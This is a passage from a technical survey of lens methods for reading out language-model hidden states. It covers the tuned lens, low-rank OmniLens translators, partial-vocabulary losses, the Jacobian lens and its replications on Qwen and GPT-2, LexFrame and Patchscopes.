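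Besides using perplexity to measure how good a forecast each readout is, Belrose and colleagues tested whether the layer at which the forecast settles, called the prediction depth, is related to when the model learned the answer. For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they compared Pythia 12B's prediction depth with the point in training after which its answer stopped changing. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Questions that the model learned late also tended to settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 to 0.66. It was higher than with the logit lens on eight tasks and lower on the other three. On a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens was trained without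 any information about learning order, so these correlations can't be a result of fitting the lens to that order.

Translators also work on layers they were not trained for. Belrose and colleagues applied each Pythia 12B translator at all the other layers and measured the rise in prediction error, which they call the transfer penalty. Penalties were small, especially between neighbouring layers. They were larger between layers with less similar covariance matrices (Spearman correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). This fits the idea that representations drift gradually with depth, although a correlation can't show that the drift causes the penalty.

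Translators trained on layers where the two outlier dimensions were present did badly on the layers before they appeared, while translators trained on those early layers lost less when applied to later ones. Presumably the later-layer translators had learned to depend on the very large values in those two dimensions, which are missing in the early layers. Belrose and colleagues also found that translators trained on the original LLaMA worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

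### The cost of a full translator

For a model of width d, each layer's translator has d² + d parameters, d² in the matrix and d in the offset. That is about 0.59 million for GPT-2 small (width 768), 16.8 million for Llama 3.1 8B (width 4,096) and 67 million for Llama 3.3 70B (width 8,192).

A model's width affects the number of parameters in a full set of translators more than its depth does. Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 24 layers, but the second is twice as wide, which raises the total from 25 million to 101 million. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B have the same width, and going from 48 layers to 64 raises the total from 1.26 billion to 1.68 billion.

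One translator per layer has, in total, 6% to 8% as many parameters as the model itself, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 405B. Training the translators takes much more memory than storing them. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) count 12 bytes per parameter in training: two for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimiser's running averages. Training one full translator per layer for the 70B model would take 64 GB, more than the 40 GB on each GPU they used.

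A researcher may also want more than one lens per layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues read six points in each layer, including the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, plus the embedding and the final normalisation. An 80-layer model would therefore need 482 lenses. With full translators, these would together have 32 billion parameters, nearly half as many as the model, and would need 388 GB during training.

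### Low-rank translators

OmniLens, the method that Pettyjohn and colleagues propose, restricts the matrix to a small change from the identity:

Aₖ = I + PQ

Q has r rows and d columns, and P has d rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Q reduces the state to r numbers, and P turns those numbers into an update to the state. P starts at zero, so each lens starts as the logit lens.

The coordinate swap is a rank-one change to the state. If Q is the row (−1, 1), it maps the state (1, 4) to the number 3. If P is the column (1, −1), it maps 3 to the update (3, −3), which is added to the state to give (4, 1). For the state (4, 1), Q gives −3 and P gives the update (−3, 3), which leads back to (1, 4). At a width of two, P and Q together have four entries, as many as the full matrix. A low-rank translator has fewer parameters than a full one only when the width d is more than twice the rank r,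 because it has 2dr + d parameters and the full translator has d² + d.

| Model | Full translator | Full, one per layer | Rank 64 | Rank 64, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 million | 7.1 million | 0.10 million | 1.2 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 million | 537 million | 0.53 million | 17 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67 million | 5.4 billion | 1.06 million | 85 million |
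| Llama 3.1 405B | 268 million | 33.8 billion | 2.11 million | 266 million |

Pettyjohn and colleagues tested low-rank lenses at nine ranks on GPT-2 small, training each for 1,000 steps, and compared them with a full-rank tuned lens. Their KL divergences measure distance from the model's output in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Agreement is how often a low-rank lens and the full-rank lens have the same top token, not how often either matches the model.

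| Rank | Share of full weights | KL, last layer | KL, mean of 12 layers | Agreement, last layer | Agreement, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 1.037 | 83.7% | 47.2% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.055 | 0.799 | 85.9% | 57.0% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 0.043 | 0.600 | 88.8% | 70.3% |
| 384 | 100% | 0.036 | 0.539 | 91.5% | 79.3% |
| Full-rank lens | 100% | 0.041 | 0.543 | | |

Pettyjohn and colleagues recommend rank 64, since larger ranks bring only small gains. At layer 0, the rank-64 lens agreed with the full-rank lens less often than average, only 56.7% of the time. They advise using at least rank 64 for work on early layers.

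The rank-384 lens has as many weights as the full-rank lens and almost the same average KL divergence, but their top tokens differ at about one position in five. A top token from an early layer depends partly on which of two equally good lenses a researcher trained. KL divergence to the model doesn't measure this disagreement, so anyone interpreting individual words from early layers should check them against a second lens.

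Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) independently developed a similar lens in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* and tested it on larger models, up to 32B for OLMo and Qwen and 27B for Gemma. They set the rank to the width divided by 32 (160 for a width of 5,120) and trained for 500 steps. Averaged over layers, their lens's KL divergence differed from the full-rank tuned lens's by 0.12 on OLMo, 0.14 on Gemma and 0.15 on Qwen. This is the most direct evidence that low-rank lenses also work on Gemma, although Trimigno and colleagues read only the residual stream.

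The two groups disagree about why low rank works. Trimigno and colleagues examined full translators trained on OLMo and concluded that they are low-rank by nature. The translators' effective rank was below 3% of the width, but their participation ratio was near half the width, so the two measures conflict. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that the best rank-64 approximation of GPT-2 small's full translators kept only 59% of the squared size of the learned change. Cutting a trained full translator down to rank 64 raised the last layer's KL divergence by 54%, whereas a translator trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full one. On GPT-2 small, low-rank training therefore finds a different solution that predicts about as well, which is possible because the loss constrains only the output. Neither group tested the other's models, so the disagreement may reflect a real difference between GPT-2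 and OLMo. Both results favour training at low rank over compressing a full translator afterwards.

### Scoring only part of the vocabulary

A low-rank translator has fewer parameters, but the lens must still score every vocabulary token at every position to compute the KL loss. Pettyjohn and colleagues process 32,768 positions at a time on GPT-2 small, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each lens produces about 1.6 billion scores at a time.

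The Top-k loss rescales the model's and the lens's distributions to sum to one over the k tokens with the highest model probability, then compares them over those tokens only. This saves a lot of memory, but it doesn't measure how much probability the lens gives to all other tokens. Suppose the model's probabilities for four tokens are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the lens gives 0.15, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4. The full KL divergence is 1.2 bits, and the lens has the wrong top token. With k = 2, both distributions rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so the loss is zero.

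Their other loss keeps the true probabilities. It computes the terms for the k most likely tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample drawn in proportion to the model's probabilities. In the example, the two likely tokens contribute 1.6 bits. The other two have a combined probability of 0.2, and sampling either of them gives 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.4) = −0.4, so the estimate is 1.2 bits, which equals the exact value. In general the estimate varies from sample to sample but is right on average. The lens's probabilities still depend on the scores of all tokens, so the program computes the scores in blocks and discards each block after adding it to a running total.

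On GPT-2 small with rank-64 lenses, the losses compared as follows.

| Loss | Peak memory | KL, last layer | KL, mean | KL, first four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,257 tokens | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 | 1.019 |
| Top 256 | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 | 1.893 |
| Top 512 | 4.8 GB | 0.050 | 0.903 | 1.631 |
| Top 256 plus 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 | 1.062 |

Top-k does well at the last layer but badly in the early ones, where the lens spreads its probability over many tokens that the loss leaves out. The sampled loss stays close to the full loss on average and uses half the memory. Its worse result at the last layer is partly chance, since runs with a larger sample ranged from 0.045 to 0.067 depending on the random seed. The sampled loss is better for comparing layers across a network, because Top-k could make an early layer seem to contain less information than it does.

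### Lenses for 70 and 405 billion parameters

With rank 64, the 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B have 509 million parameters and need 6.1 GB during training, down from 388 GB. Pettyjohn and colleagues trained them for 250 steps on 96 GPUs, which took about 1,440 GPU-hours. The 194 lenses for Llama 3 8B took about 80 GPU-hours.

Low rank made the 70B run possible. The partial-vocabulary loss was not essential, since the full loss also fitted in memory, using 35.5 GB per GPU against 34.7 GB with the sampled loss. The partial-vocabulary loss had a clearer benefit on the 8B model, where the full loss ran out of memory on texts longer than 2,048 tokens and both lower-memory losses could handle 4,096.

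Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train full-rank lenses on the 70B model, so they could not measure how much accuracy the low-rank lenses lose there. This limit comes partly from their software, which keeps all the translators on a single GPU. Spread over 96 GPUs, the 388 GB of translators would take up about 4 GB on each. The last layer's lens was still improving when training on the 70B model ended.

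The run on Llama 3.1 405B lasted only eight optimisation steps and covered about 200,000 tokens, fewer than one training step for GPT-2 small. It trained 126 lenses on texts of 256 tokens, using the Top-k loss with k = 256. The loss fell from 57.6 to 40.2. Pettyjohn and colleagues present the run as proof that the training code works at this scale, not that the lenses are useful.

### Can a trained lens skip ahead?

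In the swap example, (1, 4) could also be a real early prediction of B that the later layers change to A. The arithmetic is the same as when the later layers only relabel the coordinates, so the tuned lens learns the swap matrix and returns A in both cases. This readout is a correct translation if the swap was only a relabelling, but it misses the early prediction of B if the later layers changed the answer.

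The same problem arises in real models with questions that need more than one step. To complete "The currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is the", a model might represent "France" in a middle layer and get from there to "euro" later. If such states usually lead to "euro", the loss rewards a translator that maps them directly to "euro", and "France" may never appear in the readout. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that learned transformations may obscure intermediate steps and produce predictions that resemble the final output. Pettyjohn and colleagues report that the researchers who introduced the Jacobian lens also hold that tuned lenses can "skip ahead".

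Training the lens on the model's output doesn't answer this objection. It keeps the lens from learning information that isn't in the model, but the lens could still skip ahead to that output. The translator's simplicity is a better defence. Each layer has one matrix for all texts, so it can learn only shortcuts that hold across many texts and that a linear map can express.

There is also evidence that tuned lenses don't always reproduce the final answer. In the experiment with misleading worked examples, tuned lenses produced the early-layer predictions that were more accurate than the final output of BLOOM 560M and the GPT-Neo models. These lenses had learned to imitate the final output on ordinary text, but they still showed an answer that later layers changed. They may still skip ahead to the final answer on ordinary text, where they have had millions of tokens to learn how the model usually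 reaches it.

A tuned lens may also make early layers appear to favor common words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied published tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia 6.9B's first layer, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early top tokens changed by the last layer. The paper concludes that models start with statistical guesses and refine them. But a lens trained with the KL loss would also favor common words if an early state contained very little information for it to use. For example, if the lens gave "the" a probability of 6% at every position and no other token more than 5%, "the" would always be the top token, even if the model's average probability for "the" were also 6%.

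The paper reports that the lenses gave common tokens about the same probability at each layer as the model's last layer did, but the training loss would produce this match in any case. In a stronger test, the lenses were retrained with updates for the most frequent token cut by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes it unlikely that the lens favours the token only because it appeared so often in training. Another test, on Pythia 6.9B, moved states from one task to another without using a lens. It found that the model switches from collecting the possible answers to choosing among them at about the layer the tuned lens indicated. This supports the lens's results for the middle layers but isn't evidence about the common words in the first ones.

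Pettyjohn and colleagues regard the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens as complementary. A tuned lens estimates the model's final output from its state at some layer. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes to that state would affect the output on average, and it needs no trained translator.

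## Readouts that use the model's own later layers

The Jacobian lens takes its matrix from the model's own later layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

### From derivatives to a lens

The Jacobian of a final state with respect to an earlier one is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes when entry j of the earlier state changes, while the earlier layer's states at all other positions stay fixed. The lens averages these tables:

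Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)

The average runs over many prompts, over every position t, and over every position t′ that is the same as t or later. The readout then uses the normal output stage:

JacobianLens(hₖ) = U · Norm[Jₖhₖ]

In the two-token model whose later layers swap the coordinates, raising the first entry of a middle state by 0.1 raises the second entry of the final state by 0.1 and leaves the first unchanged. The Jacobian therefore has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which is the swap matrix that a tuned lens would have to learn.

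The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian lens leaves out any constant vector that the later layers add to every state. In the earlier example where the later layers add (3, 0), the Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the lens gives the same wrong answer as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens has no offset to correct this.

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. The program runs one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients in training) for each entry of the final state, so each prompt takes 4,096 passes on Llama 3.1 8B, whose final state has 4,096 entries. The finished matrix is the same size as the one in a full tuned-lens translator. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured changes in the second-to-last layer's output, because including the last layer sometimes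 added noise to the readouts.

### Words the model is disposed to say

Because the average includes later positions, a token can rank high when a state makes the model more likely to say it at some point, even if it is unlikely to be the next token. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why a state would contain such words. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" at the word "Jordan", before it needs them. "Basketball" is unlikely to come next, but the model may use it a sentence later.

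Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses on prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. On a question whose answer is "red" and whose hidden step is "Mars", the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5 showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments until 58% of the way through the network. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onward, skipping ahead to the answer as its critics describe.

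They then tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known word on the way to its answer, and they checked whether that word came near the top of the readout at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost none of the words on two sets. Even when fitted on only ten prompts, the Jacobian lens beat both alternatives.

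The order reverses on the usual measures of lens quality. The tuned lens was closest to Sonnet 4.5's next-token distribution at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this intended behavior, since the lens isn't meant to predict the output. KL divergence and top-1 agreement therefore can't show whether a Jacobian lens does what its designers intended.

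In the same comparison, the tuned lens's learned matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Removing the lens's offset made its readouts there almost the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage in those layers came from the offset, which is the same for every text.

Nanda's reason for using derivatives instead of a fitted prediction is that a prediction of the final state includes whatever the later layers usually go on to compute, whereas a derivative measures the response to a nudge too small to set off new computation. The derivative also holds the other positions fixed. For example, a later layer might make "hoop" likely by reading an earlier position where the model has stored "basketball". The current state usually contains something about basketball too, so a fitted predictor would predict "hoop" from it. Nudging the current state alone doesn't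 affect "hoop", so the derivative is zero.

Nanda also notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the six prompt sets. This suggests that most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. Judging by eye, Gurnee and colleagues still found that the restricted version gives better readouts than the logit lens in earlier layers.

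### Swapping one concept for another in Claude

Each row of U · Jₖ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to test whether the words in a readout affect the model's answer. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each direction a state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the two directions were the first two coordinates, the state (3, 0.5, 7) would become (0.5, 3, 7). They then ran the later layers as usual.

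For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". A wider test used 50 two-step factual prompts, with replacements picked at random from the same category. The swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' directions at different depths. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. They take this as evidence that the model uses the hidden step before it has the answer.

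Another test applied the same swap to different questions about one thing. For example, after France is swapped for China, the model should give China's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at twice the strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the state before the swap, so a swap is only informative about concepts that the lens already detects.

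Swaps along Jacobian lens directions also changed the output more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions on all three Claude models. But many of the paper's more striking results are single examples, such as readouts from Sonnet 4.5 that name a bug in some code or identify a protein from its sequence. Gurnee and colleagues say that the top tokens make no sense at some positions and layers, and that they haven't measured how often this happens.

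### Replication on Qwen

After Anthropic shared a draft with Nanda, he, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four positions, where the state vectors were unusually long. They wrote new questions for the prompts with a hidden step because the originals were designed for a stronger model.

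| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| English words as a hidden step in other languages | replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Prompts with a typo | replicated |
| Word associations | low scores, which Nanda counts as a success after reading examples |
| Reporting a swapped-in word | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a word in mind while copying text | moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | weak, and swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step |
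| Planning a rhyme | failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | failed |

Nanda considers the core claims replicated. He suggests the failures may come from errors in the experiment or from Qwen being a weaker model. He also suspects the two-step questions were too easy. Pairs such as France and Paris may be related so simply that the model can combine "French" with "capital city" in one step, which would leave no hidden step for the lens to find. But the two-step swaps are the main causal evidence on Claude, and the Qwen experiment doesn't confirm them.

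Many Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary express a whole phrase, so a lens limited to single tokens can show more. On ambiguous sentences such as puns, the lens often ranked Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" near the top. Steering the states away from those tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or a rhyme. Nanda describes this as preliminary. The team used two prompts per category and chose them because the tokens were prominent there.

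The method takes little enough compute to use on much larger models. Nanda's team used four prompts to fit a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it closely. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, hosts Jacobian lenses for open models, including Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can look at the readouts there, but hosting a lens doesn't test whether its readouts are right.

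Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor Nanda reports a test on a DeepSeek distilled model. A lens fitted to the base model would not be a safe substitute, because further training changes the later layers and therefore their derivatives. Fitting a new lens to R1-Distill-Llama-8B would take as many backward passes as fitting one to Llama 3.1 8B.

### The failed replication on GPT-2

The main negative result is the forum post mentioned earlier, in which the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium. A self-described beginner wrote new code for it with AI help and ran it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. Two checks support the code. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix gave exactly the logit lens output, and the computed derivatives matched the effects of perturbing the network to within about one part in a million.

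The main measure used 60 new prompts. At each layer, the author recorded the rank each lens gave to GPT-2's top token and took the median. On GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. The logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43 and was lower, and so better, at every layer. The Jacobian lens reportedly did better at one layer of GPT-2 medium, but this is doubtful because the ranks given for that layer put it one place behind the logit lens.

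A second measure scored each lens at layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the next five tokens in the text. The Jacobian lens was about 8 to 9 nats worse at each position, and 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

The author then made five changes to see whether the result would hold.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the lens on 150 sequences, up from 30 | logit lens still better at all 11 layers |
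| Remove the fixed score that the output stage gives each token | both much worse (at layer 0, the logit lens went from rank 43 to 910 and the Jacobian lens from 2,759 to 40,992); logit lens still better at all 11 |
| Keep only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries | Jacobian lens better at 7 of 11 layers |
| Leave the first 16 or 32 positions out of the fit | Jacobian lens's average rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937 and then 408; logit lens still better at all 11 |
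| Use GPT-2 medium | logit lens better at 22 of 23 layers |

The seven wins in the third test came from a flaw in the measure. Both lenses share GPT-2's output stage, which gives each token a fixed score regardless of the state. That score is higher for common tokens and has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens can therefore get a good rank by always returning commas and spaces, because GPT-2's own top token is often one of them. The reduced Jacobian lens did this, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler. The matrix entries left after the cut came from two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions.

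This is good evidence that the logit lens is better than the Jacobian lens at recovering GPT-2's next token. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens also did worse on that task in Sonnet 4.5, even though it was better at finding hidden steps. The GPT-2 experiment didn't include prompts with a known hidden step, so it didn't test the central claim about the Jacobian lens. The measure based on the next five tokens comes closer, but a state can dispose the model to say a word that doesn't appear within five tokens. Nanda advises using questions that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and it could be hard to find enough of them for GPT-2 small.

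The small amount of fitting data is a weaker objection. Thirty sequences are far fewer than 1,000, but ten were enough on Sonnet 4.5, and going to 150 didn't help on GPT-2. The choice of positions matters more. Leaving out the first 16 positions improved the early-layer rank by a factor of about four, and leaving out 16 more improved it by nearly five. The rank was still improving at the largest number tested, so the best version of the lens for GPT-2 may be considerably better than any in the post. The lens would still have to improve a great deal to match the logit lens.

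The author also concludes that the gap widens with model size, but on the five-token measure it was smaller on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small at every position. On GPT-2 medium it grew from 5.0 nats for the first token to 6.8 for the second and about 7.2 for the other three, compared with 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small.

### SmolLM3, OLMo3 and tied embeddings

In *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Jacobian lens does much better than the logit lens on one model and slightly worse on another. The models are Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers and tied embeddings, and OLMo3-7B, which has 32 layers and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Gu and colleagues fitted the Jacobian lens on 100 prompts with Anthropic's published code and measured every readout against the model's own output on 64 sequences of 128 tokens.

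They also tested their own method, LexFrame, which passes a state through all of the model's remaining layers and restricts only the information those layers can bring in from other positions. At order 0, it replaces each remaining layer's attention output with a typical one, estimated beforehand from ordinary text. At order 1, the state can attend to earlier positions, but the states at those positions pass through the layers under the order-0 rule. Each further order adds another round of attention, and with no limit on the order, the method is equivalent to running the full model.

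The table gives averages over layers, with KL divergence in nats.

| Readout | SmolLM3 (tied): KL | SmolLM3: top-1 agreement | OLMo3 (separate): KL | OLMo3: top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 29.06 | 4% | 5.66 | 15% |
| Jacobian lens | 7.51 | 14% | 6.19 | 13% |
| LexFrame, order 0 | 0.87 | 64% | 0.93 | 64% |
| LexFrame, order 1 | 0.16 | 86% | 0.15 | 86% |

The logit lens's distance of 29 nats from SmolLM3's output is worse than that of a uniform guess, which could be at most 11.8 nats away with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. To reach 29, a lens must be very confident in the wrong tokens. In a separate measurement on 512 positions, Gu and colleagues removed much of this excess confidence by choosing the best overall scale for the scores. The unmodified states were then 8.4 nats from SmolLM3's output, and states multiplied by one fixed matrix per layer, as in the Jacobian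 lens, were 5.2 nats away. On OLMo3, the distances were 5.6 and 5.5 nats. Most of the Jacobian lens's large lead on SmolLM3 therefore comes from the logit lens's poor scaling, and the Jacobian lens's small deficit on OLMo3 may also be due to scale.

Tied embeddings are an obvious possible explanation, but GPT-2 has them too, and the logit lens still performs best there almost everywhere. Gu and colleagues found that at SmolLM3's embedding the logit lens returns the input token at most positions, whereas on OLMo3 it almost never does. Returning the input token would make the logit lens assign high probability to the wrong token in the early layers of a tied model.

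SmolLM3's training history is also evidence that tying isn't the whole explanation. At the first released checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, the logit lens diverged from the output by only 4.8 nats. That divergence then grew sixfold, although the matrices had been tied from the start. OLMo3's logit lens also got worse during training, from 2.3 to 5.7 nats, without tied matrices.

Tying may do harm only where the early layers keep the input token's embedding, which GPT-2's first layer does not. One test would be to count how many layers the input token stays the top prediction in SmolLM3. A cleaner test would fit both lenses to a tied and an untied model with the same design, such as the OLMo-1B pair that Lopardo and colleagues used for tuned lenses. The present evidence covers two tied families that give opposite results and only one untied model, so it can't separate the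 effect of tying from the other differences between them.

Gu and colleagues also used the lenses to change predictions, moving a state along each lens's direction until the model's second choice overtook its first. On SmolLM3, this worked in 78% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 69% with the logit lens. On OLMo3, it worked in 79% and 81%. The Jacobian lens changed other tokens' probabilities more in both models, so it produced no more clean changes than the logit lens. These results are less favourable to the Jacobian lens than those on Claude, but the tests differ, because Gu and colleagues changed the next token rather than a hidden step in the model's reasoning.

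LexFrame is far closer to the model's output than the Jacobian lens or the logit lens, as expected of a method that runs the model's remaining layers. In one example, OLMo3 continues "A review of Boulter's performance in The" with "Guardian". Order 1 gives "Times", the model's second choice, at layer 12 and "Guardian" from layer 16. The Jacobian lens gives "Guardian" from layer 20 and the logit lens from layer 24. But a method that includes most of the later computation may skip hidden steps for the same reason that a tuned lens does, so closeness to the output doesn't show whether LexFrame would find "Mars" before "red".

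### What the average keeps and what it loses

A single Jacobian describes how a model responds to small changes in one text. Averaging Jacobians across texts gives a matrix that can be used on any text, but loses whatever differs between texts. Two mathematical analyses explain what remains after averaging.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the final states as a function of the state that the lens decodes. If the decoded state follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best-fitting line, by a theorem of Charles Stein. For example, suppose the later layers cube a single number h, so the slope at h is 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h follows a Laplace distribution with density ½e^(−|h|), which has heavier tails, the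 average slope is 6 and the line's slope is 12.

Yan and colleagues include this difference as an error term, along with another for curvature that a linear approximation can't capture. They found that both errors shrank on Qwen3-8B as the layer got closer to the output, and they offer this as the reason the Jacobian lens fails in early layers, where its readouts on Claude are also mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of a network holds nothing the model could put into words, or whether it does hold such content but the lens can't read it.

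In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object that the states of real models are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few enormous values. Their description of the lens assumes no distribution. The strength of the average matrix's response to a direction is the product of three quantities: the average size of the model's response to a small change in that direction, that response's consistency across later positions, and its consistency across texts.

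Because the lens averages responses over texts, a small effect that is consistent can matter more than a large one that varies. Suppose a nudge along one direction raises the score of "red" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The average response is zero, so the lens doesn't show the direction. A direction that raises the score by 0.5 in every text has an average of 0.5. The lens therefore favours information that the model uses in the same way almost everywhere, such as the topic of a document. It loses information that changes from word to word, such as part of speech, and information whose meaning depends on an earlier instruction, such as "today is opposite day".

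Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer that learned to track hidden variables in artificial sequences, where they could set how consistent each variable was. The theory correctly predicted which variables the lens would favour. They also proposed variants of the lens that weight later positions differently. If a nudge changes a score by +1, −1, +1 and −1 at four successive positions, the ordinary average is zero, but an average with alternating signs would recover the effect.

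Measurements by Gu and colleagues suggest that the loss is large in practice. In the middle layers, the direction that raises a given token's score varies widely, with an average cosine similarity between two texts of about 0.09 in SmolLM3 and 0.12 in OLMo3. Gu and colleagues prove that if a lens uses one fixed direction per token, its average cosine similarity with the model's own directions can't exceed the square root of that number, or about 0.30 in SmolLM3 and 0.35 in OLMo3. This limit applies to the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, however much data a researcher uses to fit them. It concerns only directions, so a lens can still have a low KL divergence.

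The average is also uneven across positions. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of pairs carried most of the total effect. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a near neighbour, while others involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. When they kept only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions, the lens recovered hidden steps better. They also tried to build separate lenses for nearby and distant effects, but the two abilities improved and worsened together.

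Gurnee and colleagues tried several variants on Sonnet 4.5 and found that most made little difference. Holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives somewhat increased the causal effect of the lens's directions. Without averaging, a researcher can treat certain nonlinear steps as constants and obtain a matrix that reproduces the model's output exactly for one prompt. A commenter on Nanda's review reports doing this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 14B. Each matrix is valid only for its own prompt, so it can't serve as a general lens.

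### Readouts in whole phrases

The lenses described so far return only single tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read a transcript involving blackmail, the Jacobian lens could show only "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" that can return whole words. They had Claude write short passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words, then used the model's average state just before each word as that word's direction. This lens returned "blackmail". It also kept working on hidden steps several tokens long, where the Jacobian lens declined sharply, but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

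Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses the model to put one of its own intermediate states into words. A researcher runs the model on one text and copies the state at some layer and position. They then run the model on a second prompt, replace the state at one of the prompt's tokens with the copied state, and let the model continue writing. If the second prompt is "cat → cat; rain → rain; x →" and the copied state replaces the one at "x", the model should continue with the word the state represents. If the prompt asks for a description, the model can answer in a phrase or a sentence.

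Patchscopes and LexFrame both run an intermediate state through the model's own later layers. LexFrame keeps the original text around the state, so its readout tends towards the model's original prediction. Patchscopes copies the state into a new prompt, so the later layers receive only that state and the new prompt. This makes it easier to ask about something other than the next token, and it doesn't require fitting a matrix for each layer. But the readout also depends on the wording of the new prompt, and a fluent answer may contain details that were never in the state.

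Gurnee and colleagues consider free-text methods of this kind more expressive than the Jacobian lens, but they also think these methods need much more compute and are more likely to produce descriptions with no basis in the model's states. Their "oracle lens" trains a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose phrases and rewards it when the phrases' directions add up to something close to the original state. On the blackmail transcript, it produced phrases about exposing an affair. The method required training two additional models, and its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the states on average.

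## What layer count changes

A researcher comparing readouts from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80, has to decide which layers correspond. Counting from the start, layer 8 of GPT-2 small corresponds to layer 8 of Llama. Counting back from the end, it corresponds to layer 76, because both models then have four layers left. By relative depth, it corresponds to about layer 53, because both layers are two-thirds of the way through their networks.

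The match is coarse because one layer of a 12-layer model covers as much relative depth as 6.7 layers of an 80-layer model, so layer 53 stands for a range from about 50 to 57. The match also depends on how the layers are numbered. In code that counts from 0, "layer 8" is the ninth layer, at relative depth 0.75, and its counterpart is the sixtieth layer, which the same code calls layer 59.

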